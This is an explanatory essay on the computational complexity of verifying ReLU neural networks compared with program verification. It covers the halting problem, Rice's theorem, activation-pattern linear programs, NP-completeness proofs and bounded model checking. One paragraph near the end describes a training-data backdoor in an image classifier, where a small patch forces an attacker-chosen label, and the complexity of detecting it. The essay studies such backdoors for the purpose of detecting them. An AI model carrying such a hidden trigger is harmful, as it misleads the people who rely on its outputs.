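# Decidability and NP-hardness of ReLU network verification, compared with undecidable program verification

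## What is verification, and why can no algorithm verify every program?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Computer scientists developed formal verification for hardware and software. They now also apply it to neural networks, because these help steer cars and diagnose patients, where even a rare failure can do serious harm.

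No algorithm can verify every computer program, which follows from an argument Alan Turing published in 1936. An algorithm can, however, verify any feedforward network with ReLU activations, a large and common class of neural networks. But the problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time on some networks. It is harder to say how much easier this makes verifying a network than verifying a program, and the answer depends on how the terms are defined.

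### Programs, networks and queries

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. For example, a program that returns the larger of two input numbers, x1 and x2, could have the specification that its output is at least x1, at least x2, and equal to one of them. Programmers can also write requirements into the code as assertions, which are conditions that must hold whenever execution reaches their line. A program violates an assertion if at least one run reaches that line when the condition is false.

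A neural network computes by layers of arithmetic. In the definition that Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses, a layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix A of weights, adds a list b of further constants called biases, and applies an activation function f, so that its output is f(Ax + b). The output of each layer is the input of the next, and nothing flows back, which is what "feedforward" means. In a ReLU network the weights and biases are rational numbers, and the hidden neurons apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to their weighted sums. With one hidden layer the whole network is therefore

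N(x) = A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and deeper networks nest the same step.

A network can compute the larger of two numbers too. Bollig's example has three hidden neurons and outputs

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

The last two terms always add up to x2, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which x1 exceeds x2. So the network meets the specification on every input, and the proof took two lines. Bollig then gives the same three neurons different weights:

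0.24 · ReLU(0.33x1 + 0.2x2) + 0.84 · ReLU(−0.1x1 + 1.13x2) + 0.97 · ReLU(1.03x1 − 1.03x2) + 0.07.

It is much harder to tell what this second network computes. It outputs 3.049 on the input (3, 2) and 9.026 on (4, 9), so a tester might well conclude that it returns the larger number with a small error. But on (10, 0) it outputs 10.853, because the middle neuron outputs 0 once x2 falls below roughly an eleventh of x1, and neither test was in that region.

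A verification query is a yes-or-no question: does any input in an allowed set give an output in a forbidden set? For the network above, let the allowed inputs be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10, and the forbidden outputs be all numbers above 10.5. The answer is yes, because the input (10, 0) gives a forbidden output. Such an input is called a violation, and a network with no violations is safe for that query.

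The query researchers most often have in mind is local robustness. An image classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. For a particular image that the network classifies as a dog, the allowed set contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small ε, and the forbidden set contains every output in which another class scores at least as high as "dog". A violation is an image that looks the same to a person but that the network may label differently. Local robustness is a weaker requirement than classifying dogs correctly. Bollig explains that people settle for it because nobody can define mathematically which images show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network.

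### The vocabulary of difficulty

A verifier is an algorithm that takes a system and a query and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system. Suppose a verifier bounds each neuron of Bollig's first network separately, for inputs between 0 and 10, and the forbidden outputs are those above 15. The first two neurons each output at most 10 and the third outputs exactly 0, so the verifier bounds the network's output by 20. This bound doesn't rule out outputs above 15, so the verifier returns "unknown", although the true maximum is 10. The verifier is sound because its bounds are never too small, but it is not complete, because a complete verifier is a sound one that settles every query given enough time.

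A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, because an algorithm can try dividing it by every smaller number greater than 1. Such an algorithm may be slow, so theorists also ask whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so it runs in polynomial time. Searching through all 2ⁿ settings of n switches takes longer than polynomial time.

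Between the easy problems and the hopeless ones lies a large class called NP. A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a formula such as

(p or q or not r) and (not p or not q or r),

built from clauses of three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Here p = true, q = false does it, whatever r is, and anyone can check that at a glance. Finding such an assignment among the 2ⁿ candidates for n variables may be another matter.

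The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have short proofs. For example, deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment is in coNP, because a single assignment that makes it false proves that the answer is no. Reversing a yes-or-no question turns an NP problem into a coNP problem, and vice versa. This happens often in verification. If "does a violation exist?" is in NP, then "is the network safe?" is in coNP.

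Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another that preserve the answer. For instance, 3-SAT allows only three literals per clause, but we can replace a longer clause (a or b or c or d) with the two clauses (a or b or e) and (not e or c or d), where e is a new variable. Some value of e makes both clauses true exactly when at least one of a, b, c and d is true. So any algorithm for 3-SAT can also solve the version with four literals per clause. If a problem known to be hard reduces to a new one, the new one is at least as hard.

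A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete, and so is 3-SAT. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which is first on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of million-dollar problems, according to Cook's *The Importance of the P versus NP Question*. Most theorists expect the answer to be no, but P ≠ NP remains unproved. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which has counted as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

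The claim that an NP-complete problem has no fast algorithm depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which is very well supported but unproven, whereas the undecidability of program verification has been proved without relying on any conjecture.

### The halting problem

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an idealised computer with a finite list of internal conditions and an unlimited tape divided into squares. The machine reads, writes and erases symbols on the tape, moving one square at a time. Turing encoded each machine as a number, so one machine's description could be another machine's input. He then constructed a universal machine that reads a description and carries out the computation it describes. The rest of the argument depends on treating programs as data in this way.

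Turing intended his machines to run forever, printing the binary digits of a number. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits and "circular" if it prints only finitely many. Suppose a machine D could always determine from a machine's description whether that machine is circular. Then one could build a machine H that goes through all descriptions in order, uses D to discard the circular machines, and prints the first digit of the first circle-free machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. Each of these steps finishes, so H is circle-free, and its own description must appear in the list, say as the k-th circle-free machine. When H reaches that description, it has to compute its own k-th digit, but the only way it can do so is to repeat the same computation. It gets stuck and prints nothing more, which makes it circular. This contradiction shows that D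 cannot exist.

Turing used this to prove that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. If printing the symbol 0 means reporting an error, then no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary program, whether it will ever report an error.

The version now in textbooks concerns whether a given program eventually halts on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper. They find the familiar argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene. The name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis's 1958 book. They still consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other.

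The argument itself is short. Suppose that a function `halts(p, x)` always stops and correctly returns whether program p halts on input x. Then a programmer can write:

```
def q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass      # loop forever
    else:
        return                # stop at once
```

On input p, the program q does the opposite of what p does when p receives its own text. If q halts on its own text, then `halts(q, q)` returns true and q loops forever. If q does not halt on its own text, then `halts(q, q)` returns false and q stops at once. Both cases are contradictory, so nobody can write `halts`. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) supplied the definitions and intermediate lemmas for this argument, and their proof program verified each step.

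### From halting to assertions

A verifier for assertions does not, on the face of it, have to solve the halting problem. It only has to determine whether a program can reach an assertion that fails. But take any program P and any input w, delete whatever assertions P contains, and build this program:

```
def main():
    P(w)
    assert False
```

The assertion on the last line fails whenever execution reaches it, which happens if and only if P halts on w. If a sound and complete verifier always stopped, we could run it on `main` to decide whether P halts on w. No algorithm can do that for every P and w, so no such verifier exists. Course slides from DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, make the same point with a program whose first line calls something that might run forever and whose second line launches nuclear weapons.

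This is a reduction in the sense above, and it is very easy to compute, since it adds only a line or two to P. `main` takes no input, so the specification covers a single run of a single program. The difficulty therefore does not come from the number of inputs a verifier has to consider.

If P halts on w, running it will eventually show this. Similarly, if a program violates an assertion, a search that runs it on more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually find the violation. No procedure can eventually confirm every safe program. If one existed, we could alternate between it and the search for violations, and one of the two would always finish, which would make the problem decidable. So every such violation has a finite proof, but no proof method covers every safe program. NP has a similar asymmetry, except that the proof of a yes-answer must also be short.

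### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the limit extends beyond halting and assertions: no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute.

The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its author wrote it. A program computes a partial function: it assigns an output to each input on which it halts, and nothing to the others. Call a property of programs extensional if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have it or both lack it. "Returns the larger of its two inputs" is extensional; "contains fewer than a hundred lines" is not. Call the property non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. Rice's theorem is then:

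> For every non-trivial extensional property, no algorithm decides, given an arbitrary program, whether the program has the property.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for the sets of numbers that programs can list, but the content is the same. He explained that no general method can extract any information from a program about the set it lists.

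The proof that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives is again a reduction from halting. Let u be a program that loops forever on every input, and suppose first that u lacks the property. Since the property is non-trivial, some program a has it. Now take any program P and input w, and build a program T that does the following on input y:

1. Run P on w and throw away the result.
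2. Run a on y and return what it returns.

If P halts on w, T finishes its first step and then computes the same function as a, so T has the property. If P does not halt on w, T never finishes its first step, so it computes the same function as u and lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide whether P halts on w. If instead u has the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property, and reversing the answers of an algorithm that decides one property decides the other.

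For the earlier example, let a be the program that returns the larger of two numbers. Then T returns the larger of two numbers if and only if P halts on w, so no algorithm can check even this simple specification for all programs. The proof depends on both hypotheses. Non-triviality provides the program a, and extensionality ensures that T has the property when it behaves the same way as a, even though their texts differ.

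No algorithm can verify every program even if we admit only programs that always stop, a case Rice considered. The same is true if we admit only programs that compute primitive recursive functions, using loops whose number of passes is fixed before they begin. For example, given a program P and an input w, let f(n) be 1 if P halts on w within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Every call of f stops, since it simulates only n steps. Yet f returns 0 on every n exactly when P never halts on w, so checking the specification "f always returns 0" is as hard as deciding whether P halts on w.

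### What the theorem excludes and what it leaves open

By Rice's theorem, no automatic method can handle every program, always stop and always be right. According to teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University, any static analysis tool, meaning one that examines a program without running it, must therefore give up at least one of soundness, completeness and guaranteed termination.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato make this precise in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They model a verifier as an algorithm that takes a program and an assertion about it, always stops, and returns either "true" or "don't know". They assume that the verifier is sound, that it proves at least one assertion about each program, and that whenever it proves an assertion it also proves any weaker ones. For extensional assertions, such a verifier can prove every true assertion only if all the assertions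 it can be given are trivial, meaning that each holds for all programs or for none.

Rice's theorem is about algorithms that must handle every program, and it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. For example, a programmer can verify code that compares x1 with x2 and returns the larger by checking two cases. Rice acknowledged this himself: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

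The theorem also allows verifiers that sometimes return "unknown", and it doesn't limit how rarely they do so. Cousot and colleagues show how such a verifier can be improved. Suppose a sound verifier fails to prove some true assertion about a program Q. Add a special case that returns "true" for this program and this assertion. The new verifier is still sound and proves strictly more than the old one, so no sound verifier is the best possible for non-trivial assertions of this kind. (Whoever adds the special case has to know by other means that the assertion is true.) The theorem also doesn't determine how often hard cases arise in the code that people actually write, and software verification relies on the difference between that code and the worst case.

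Properties outside the theorem's scope may also be decidable. Examples include a program's length and whether a program halts on a given input within a given number of steps, which we can check by running it for that many steps. But a property outside the scope of Rice's theorem is not guaranteed to be decidable. Cousot and colleagues mention an extension of the theorem, due to Andrea Asperti, that covers some properties involving a program's running time.

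### The need for unlimited time and memory

As the step-limited example suggests, the argument requires that there be no computable bound on how long a halting run can last. In the program `main`, the call to P on w may take any number of steps. If there were such a bound, one could run P on w for that many steps and, if it had not halted, conclude that it never would.

The halting problem is undecidable only if programs can use unlimited memory. A deterministic program that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory contents and the same next instruction, will repeat itself forever. Hamkins and Nenu observe that this kind of non-halting is easy to recognise when it occurs. The hard cases are computations that run forever without repeating a state, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that doesn't exist. Such a computation needs ever more memory, which Turing's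 endless tape supplies. A program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so it must eventually halt or repeat one. Its halting problem is therefore decidable in principle, even if the number of states is enormous.

The same time limit must also hold for every input. The function f above stops on every input, but its running time grows with n, so verifying such functions would still require solving the halting problem. If a Turing machine stops within 1,000 steps on every input, it can reach only about the first 1,000 squares of its tape. The rest of the tape cannot affect the run, so a verifier needs to check only finitely many beginnings of the input.

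A ReLU network has a restricted running time. It performs the same multiplications, additions and ReLU operations on every input, one layer after another, and then stops. No fixed network can run an arbitrary program P until it halts, because P may need more steps than the network has layers, so the reduction from the halting problem does not apply. But the finite check that works for the 1,000-step machine does not work here either, because the network's inputs are real numbers. Even a tiny box around an image contains infinitely many inputs, and the network's output can depend on every digit of them.

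## Why is the verification of a ReLU network decidable?

A ReLU network has infinitely many possible inputs, but it applies one of finitely many linear formulas to each. Each ReLU either passes on its weighted sum or outputs 0. Once we know which every ReLU does, the network reduces to a single linear formula, and a query about a linear formula is easy to settle. A verifier can therefore check all the combinations one by one.

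### From a network to linear programs

Let s be a neuron's weighted sum, including its bias, and z its output. The equation z = max(0, s) holds exactly when at least one of these two statements does:

- s ≥ 0 and z = s, in which case the ReLU is active;
- s ≤ 0 and z = 0, in which case it is inactive.

An activation pattern is a choice of one of these statements for every ReLU in the network. Under a fixed pattern, each ReLU contributes one linear equation and one linear inequality, and each s is a linear expression in the outputs of the previous layer. The query usually consists of linear inequalities too. For example, "this pixel differs from the original by at most ε" is two linear inequalities. The constraints from the network and the query together form a linear program, which is a system of linear inequalities over real variables (an equation counts as two inequalities). This program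 has a solution exactly when some allowed input produces both the chosen pattern and a forbidden output.

A linear program also has infinitely many candidate solutions, but an algorithm can remove its variables one at a time. To remove x, it rewrites every inequality containing x as a lower or an upper bound on x, and requires each lower bound to be at most each upper bound. For instance, x ≥ y + 1 and x ≤ 3 become y + 1 ≤ 3. When no variables remain, the inequalities only compare numbers, so each is either true or false. This method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, can generate an enormous number of inequalities, but other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

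A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ activation patterns, so a verifier solves at most 2ⁿ linear programs. If any of them has a solution, that solution contains a violation; otherwise, the network is safe. The procedure always stops with the right answer, so the problem is decidable. For local robustness, the verifier solves one linear program for each pattern and each rival class, because it is a violation if even one rival class scores at least as high as "dog".

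Gokavarapu (2025) describes the geometry behind this procedure in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*. The patterns divide the input space into regions with flat sides, and on each region the network computes Ax + c for some fixed matrix A and list of constants c. Two patterns can share an input only if every ReLU on which they differ has a weighted sum of exactly 0 there. Both statements then give z = 0, so the two patterns give the same output for that input.

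Trying every pattern is infeasible in practice. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Their verifier succeeded because it had to consider only a small fraction of them.

### A network with two ReLUs

The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1)

is small enough to check by hand. Let the allowed inputs be the numbers from 0 to 2, and consider two queries. In one the forbidden outputs are those of at least 0.9, and in the other those of at least 1.1. Two ReLUs have four patterns:

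| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Allowed inputs with this pattern | f(x) | Inputs with f(x) ≥ 0.9 | Inputs with f(x) ≥ 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1 | none |
| active | active | 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 2 − x | 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 | none |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 | none | none |
| inactive | active | none | – | none | none |

The output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. For the first query, the violations are all the inputs from 0.9 to 1.1. A tester who tried 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 would see no output above 0.5. A verifier that starts with the first row can stop there, because one violation is enough to answer the query.

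For the second query, the verifier has to rule out all four patterns, and each has a short refutation. When both ReLUs are active, for example, a violation would need x ≥ 1 and 2 − x ≥ 1.1. Adding these gives 2 ≥ 2.1, which is false. By Farkas' lemma, every linear program without a solution has a refutation of this kind. One can multiply some of the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them so that the variables cancel and a false comparison remains. With d variables, at most d + 1 of the inequalities are needed. Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers output the multipliers. A small separate program could then check them in exact arithmetic, even if the verifier itself had rounded its numbers.

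### Short proofs that a network is unsafe

Enumeration shows that the problem is decidable, but not that it is in NP. For that, every unsafe network must have a short proof that it is unsafe, and the proof must be quick to check.

Katz and colleagues used a violation as the proof. To check it, one runs the network on the violation and confirms that the input is allowed and the output forbidden, which takes polynomial time in the size of the query and the length of the input. However, a proof in NP must also have a length at most polynomial in that of the query, and they gave no bound on the length of a violation. If a network's only violations were irrational, nobody could write one down as a finite list of digits. Even if some violation consisted of fractions, their numerators and denominators might have exponentially many digits.

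Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out this gap. They did not doubt the result, and they repaired the argument by using the activation pattern as the proof:

1. The proof consists of n bits, one for each ReLU, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.
2. To check it, an algorithm writes down the linear program for this pattern and solves it. The program's length is proportional to that of the network and the query together, so this takes polynomial time.
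3. If the linear program has a solution, the input values in that solution are a violation.
4. Conversely, suppose that a violation exists. Run the network on it, and record 1 for each ReLU whose weighted sum is at least 0 and 0 for each of the others. The linear program for this pattern has a solution, namely the violation together with the values of all the neurons.

So a network is unsafe exactly when some string of n bits passes the check, and the verification query is in NP. Step 4 may begin with a violating input that has infinitely many digits, because the step only shows that a suitable pattern exists and the input never has to be written down.

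The same argument also gives the missing bound. An expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), uses the standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Every unsafe network therefore has a violation of polynomial length.

The reason is easiest to see when the allowed set is bounded, because the solutions then form a solid with flat sides and corners. In the example, when both ReLUs are active and outputs of at least 0.9 are forbidden, the solutions are the numbers from 1 to 1.1. These include π/3, which has infinitely many digits, but also the corners 1 and 11/10. At a corner, enough inequalities hold with equality to determine every variable, so the corner is the solution of a system of linear equations. By Cramer's rule, each of its coordinates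 is a quotient of two determinants. A determinant with k rows is a sum of k! products of k numbers each. If these numbers are integers of at most b bits, the determinant has at most about kb + k log₂ k bits, which is polynomial in k and b.

This bound removes the obstacle to guessing the input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), for example, proves that a related problem is in NP by guessing a rational input of polynomial length.

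### Why the boundary cases do no harm

The linear programs above use only ≥ and ≤. This is enough because ReLU is continuous, so its two formulas give the same output at s = 0. It would not be enough for a neuron that outputs 0 when s < 0 and 1 when s ≥ 0. If we replaced s < 0 with s ≤ 0, the linear program would allow the output 0 at s = 0, where the true output is 1, and a verifier could report a violation that doesn't exist.

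Sälzer and Lange's later version also covers such functions if they consist of finitely many linear pieces. It replaces a strict condition such as s < 0 with s ≤ t, where t is a new variable, and looks for a solution in which t is negative. Linear programming can do this because it can minimize a variable. The same method works for queries with strict inequalities, such as whether another class scores higher than "dog".

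Queries may also combine inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". For each "or", the proof specifies which alternative holds, adding at most one choice per alternative in the query. A "not" in front of an inequality reverses it and makes it strict.

### Few ReLUs, and proofs of safety

In Sälzer and Lange's proof, the only thing to guess is the state of each ReLU, so verification takes polynomial time if we limit the number of ReLUs to a constant. A network with 10 ReLUs needs at most 1,024 linear programs regardless of its number of inputs, although each linear program gets longer as the number of inputs grows. A network without ReLUs needs only one linear program.

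Since the verification query is in NP, proving safety is a coNP problem. An unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe, either a pattern or a violation, but enumeration proves safety by refuting every pattern, and there may be 2ⁿ of them. Some safe networks have much shorter proofs. But verification is also NP-hard, by a reduction from 3-SAT, so if every safe network had a short proof that could be checked quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists consider false.

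This asymmetry is milder than the one for programs, where no method can prove every safe program safe. For ReLU networks, such a method exists, but its proofs may be exponentially long.

### All patterns in one mixed-integer program

One can combine all the patterns into a single problem, rather than write a separate linear program for each, by giving each ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. A linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer program, and companies have long used general solvers for these in planning and scheduling.

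Suppose we know that a neuron's weighted sum s always lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. The encoding then consists of four inequalities:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ uδ
- z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0. Together with the first, it gives z = 0, and the second then gives s ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive. If δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes z ≤ s. Together with the second, it gives z = s, and the first then gives s ≥ 0, so the ReLU is active. In each case, the remaining upper bound on z holds automatically because s lies between l and u. Gokavarapu proves that the encoding is exact, meaning that it admits every correct pair (s, z) and no others.

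In the example, the weighted sum of the second ReLU, x − 1, lies between −1 and 1. Its inequalities are z ≥ 0, z ≥ x − 1, z ≤ δ and z ≤ x − δ. The weighted sum of the first ReLU is x, which is never negative on the allowed inputs, so we can replace that ReLU's output with x. The mixed-integer program therefore has only one δ, and two cases instead of four. As *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes, only unstable neurons need such a variable. These are the ReLUs that the verifier's bounds cannot show to be always active or always inactive on the allowed inputs.

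Interval arithmetic is a simple way to find l and u, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) applies it one layer at a time. If x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, then 3x1 − 2x2 + 1 lies between −1 and 4. A ReLU applied to this sum outputs between 0 and 4, and we use that range to compute the bounds for the next layer. The encoding stays exact if the bounds are wider than necessary, though it usually becomes harder to solve. But bounds that are too narrow make the verifier unsound. If we wrongly set u = 0.5 for the second ReLU of the example, the encoding would exclude every x above 1.5, and the solver would miss any violation there.

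The encoding needs finite bounds for every unstable neuron, and interval arithmetic provides them only if the inputs are bounded. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) therefore assumes a finite lower and upper limit for each input. Sälzer and Lange give the possibility of unbounded inputs as a reason not to base their proof on mixed-integer programs. Enumerating patterns needs no such limits. For example, if we allow all real numbers as inputs to f, the same four patterns show that its output never reaches 1.1. In principle, the bound on the length of a violation also yields limits for the encoding, but they would be extremely large. Unbounded inputs are rarely a problem in practice, because pixels and sensor readings have limited ranges.

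### Specifications with "for all" and "there is"

A verification query has the form "there is an input such that...", but some specifications need more than this. For example, if a network should be able to produce every output in some range, then for every output in the range there must be an input that produces it. Running the network once cannot confirm a violation, because a violation is an output in the range that no input produces.

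Such specifications are still decidable. Bollig expresses them in linear real arithmetic, a logical language whose formulas consist of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, combined with "and", "or", "not", "for all real numbers x" and "there is a real number x". A ReLU with weighted sum s and output z becomes the formula

(s ≤ 0 and z = 0) or (s > 0 and z = s).

Joining these formulas for all the neurons gives a formula for the whole network, whose length is polynomial in the network's size. In the example, the statement that f produces every output from 0 to 1 is

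for all y with 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, there is an x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and f(x) = y.

It is true, because x = y always works.

Bollig decides whether any given statement of this kind is true using Büchi automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read an infinite string of symbols and accept it if they pass through certain states infinitely often. A real number can be written as such a string, consisting of a sign, some binary digits, a point, and infinitely many further digits. An automaton can read several numbers together, one digit of each at a time. To check that x + y = z, it needs to track little more than a carry, so finitely many states are enough.

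One can build an automaton for any formula from automata for addition and comparison. For "or", one combines two automata into one that accepts whatever either of them accepts. For "not", one constructs an automaton that accepts exactly the correctly written strings that the original rejects. For "there is an x", one deletes the digits of x from the labels on the transitions, so that the new automaton accepts whenever some choice of those digits would have made the original accept. "For all x" means "there is no x for which not", so it can be built from the previous two. The statement is true exactly when the final automaton accepts something, which an algorithm can check by searching its finite diagram for a reachable loop through an accepting state.

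This method can take a lot of time and memory, because a "there is" followed by a "not" may make the automaton exponentially larger. Many useful specifications avoid this problem because they don't mix "there is" with "for all". For example, two networks agree on all allowed inputs if there is no allowed input on which they differ. Bollig shows that verification is NP-complete for specifications that use only "there is", and coNP-complete for their negations.

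Sälzer and Lange left open how hard the mixed specifications are. Wurm (2026) answers this in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, using a theorem about linear real arithmetic that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. The answer places these specifications in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger complexity classes with NP and coNP at its first level. Each switch between "there is" and "for all" moves a specification up by at most one level. Because the input determines the neurons' values, they add no further switches. Guessing an activation pattern and solving a linear program is the first-level case of Sontag's theorem, and Wurm remarks that verification researchers had been reproving this case for a decade.

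Wurm gives a natural example at the second level. An attacker who supplies training data can plant a backdoor in an image classifier, so that any image carrying a certain small patch gets the attacker's chosen label. Checking a network for such a backdoor means deciding whether some patch causes every image carrying it to get this label. Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level if each pixel of the patch takes one of finitely many values. It therefore can't be solved with a polynomial number of robustness queries unless the hierarchy collapses to finitely many levels, which theorists consider unlikely.

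The argument works only when the unknowns are inputs. If a specification also covers all small changes to the network's weights, for instance because a hardware fault might flip bits in memory, an unknown weight multiplies an unknown neuron value, and the formula is no longer linear. Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic with multiplication is also decidable, so an algorithm still exists, but the problem becomes harder. Wurm shows that, with unknown weights, finding a violation is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, which a single linear program can verify when the weights are fixed.

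## Can a network be checked as a program without loops?

A ReLU network can be written as an ordinary program, for instance in C, with the verification query as an assertion that a software verifier can check. Bounded model checking, a widely used verification method, cannot prove every safe program safe, because loops may run without limit. But it is complete for feedforward networks, whose programs have no such loops.

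### Unrolling a loop

The method began with hardware in 1999, when Biere, Cimatti and colleagues published *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. They treated a circuit as a machine that moves from state to state, and searched for runs of a fixed length k that violated the required property. To do this, they wrote a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when such a run exists, and gave it to a satisfiability solver. If the solver found no solution, they increased k.

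Clarke, Kroening and Lerda, in *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs*, applied the method to C in 2004. Their tool, CBMC, first has to remove the loops. Take this program, where n may be any integer from 0 to 1000:

```c
int i = 0, s = 0;
while (i < n) {
    s = s + i;
    i = i + 1;
}
assert(s != 10);
```

CBMC replaces the loop with k copies of its body, and puts each copy inside an `if` with the loop's condition. For k = 2 the result is:

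```c
int i = 0, s = 0;
if (i < n) {
    s = s + i;  i = i + 1;
    if (i < n) {
        s = s + i;  i = i + 1;
        assert(!(i < n));     // unwinding assertion
    }
}
assert(s != 10);
```

CBMC then turns this code into equations. The assignment i = i + 1 would be false as an equation, so CBMC gives the variable a new name each time it changes, as in i1 = i0 + 1. For each `if`, it computes both alternatives and adds an equation that selects one of them. Since a C integer has a fixed number of bits, additions and comparisons become small Boolean circuits. The solver then looks for values that satisfy all the equations but make an assertion false.

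With k = 4 it finds no way to make s equal to 10. With k = 5 it finds n = 5, because 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

The unwinding assertion fails if some run needs more than k passes through the loop, which shows that k must be increased. If we change the last line to `assert(s != 11)`, the program is safe, because s can only be 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on. But CBMC cannot prove this until k = 1000, when the unwinding assertion holds for every n. For smaller k, it only rules out violations in runs of at most k passes. In *CBMC*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) therefore describe the tool as proving safety "under a given bound".

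### When is the bound large enough?

For some programs, no bound k is large enough. The program `main` from the halting argument is safe if P runs forever, but the unwinding assertion then fails for every k, so the tool never finishes. No algorithm can compute a sufficient k for every program that has one and also report when none exists, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

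A system with finitely many states always has a sufficient k. Biere and colleagues define its diameter as the smallest number d such that any state reachable from another can be reached from it in at most d steps. If no run of up to d steps reaches a bad state, then no run does.

Finding d may be difficult, though. A formula for checking that d is large enough must express that for every path of d + 1 steps there is a shorter path between the same two states. Ordinary satisfiability solvers do not accept this combination of "for every" and "there is". They can find the length of the longest path that repeats no state, which is also a sufficient bound but may be far larger than necessary. If every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, yet a path can visit all the states before it repeats one. A circuit with n bits of memory may have 2ⁿ states. For one circuit that controlled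 access to a shared resource, Biere and colleagues had no bound and could show only that it had no violations of length 5 or 10.

### A network in C

In a feedforward network the bound is known from the start. Here is the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1) again, with the query whether any input from 0 to 2 gives an output of at least 1.1:

```c
float relu(float s) { return s > 0 ? s : 0; }

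int main() {
    float x = any_float();       // x may have any value
    assume(x >= 0 && x <= 2);    // allowed inputs
    float z1 = relu(x);
    float z2 = relu(x - 1);
    float y  = z1 - 2 * z2;
    assert(y < 1.1f);            // fails on a forbidden output
}
```

The functions `any_float` and `assume` are instructions to the verifier. There is no loop to unroll, and each variable receives a value only once, so we can read the formula straight off the code:

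- 0 ≤ x ≤ 2
- z1 = x if x > 0, and 0 otherwise
- z2 = x − 1 if x − 1 > 0, and 0 otherwise
- y = z1 − 2 · z2
- y ≥ 1.1

No values satisfy all five lines, so the assertion never fails. Like the mixed-integer program, this single formula covers all four activation patterns.

The code for a larger network usually does have loops, because programmers write a matrix multiplication as

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 256; i++)
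    for (int j = 0; j < 256; j++)
        s[i] += A[i][j] * x[j];
```

The loop limits are constants, so 256 copies of each loop body are enough for every input. Bounded model checking can therefore settle every query about such a network, given enough time and memory. The unrolled code is roughly as long as the list of weights, which for this layer means 65,536 multiplications. In theory, unrolling therefore takes little computation, and any exponential growth in computation comes from the solver. A network that feeds its output back into itself can also be unrolled if the number of repetitions is known beforehand, but without such a limit the unrolling never ends.

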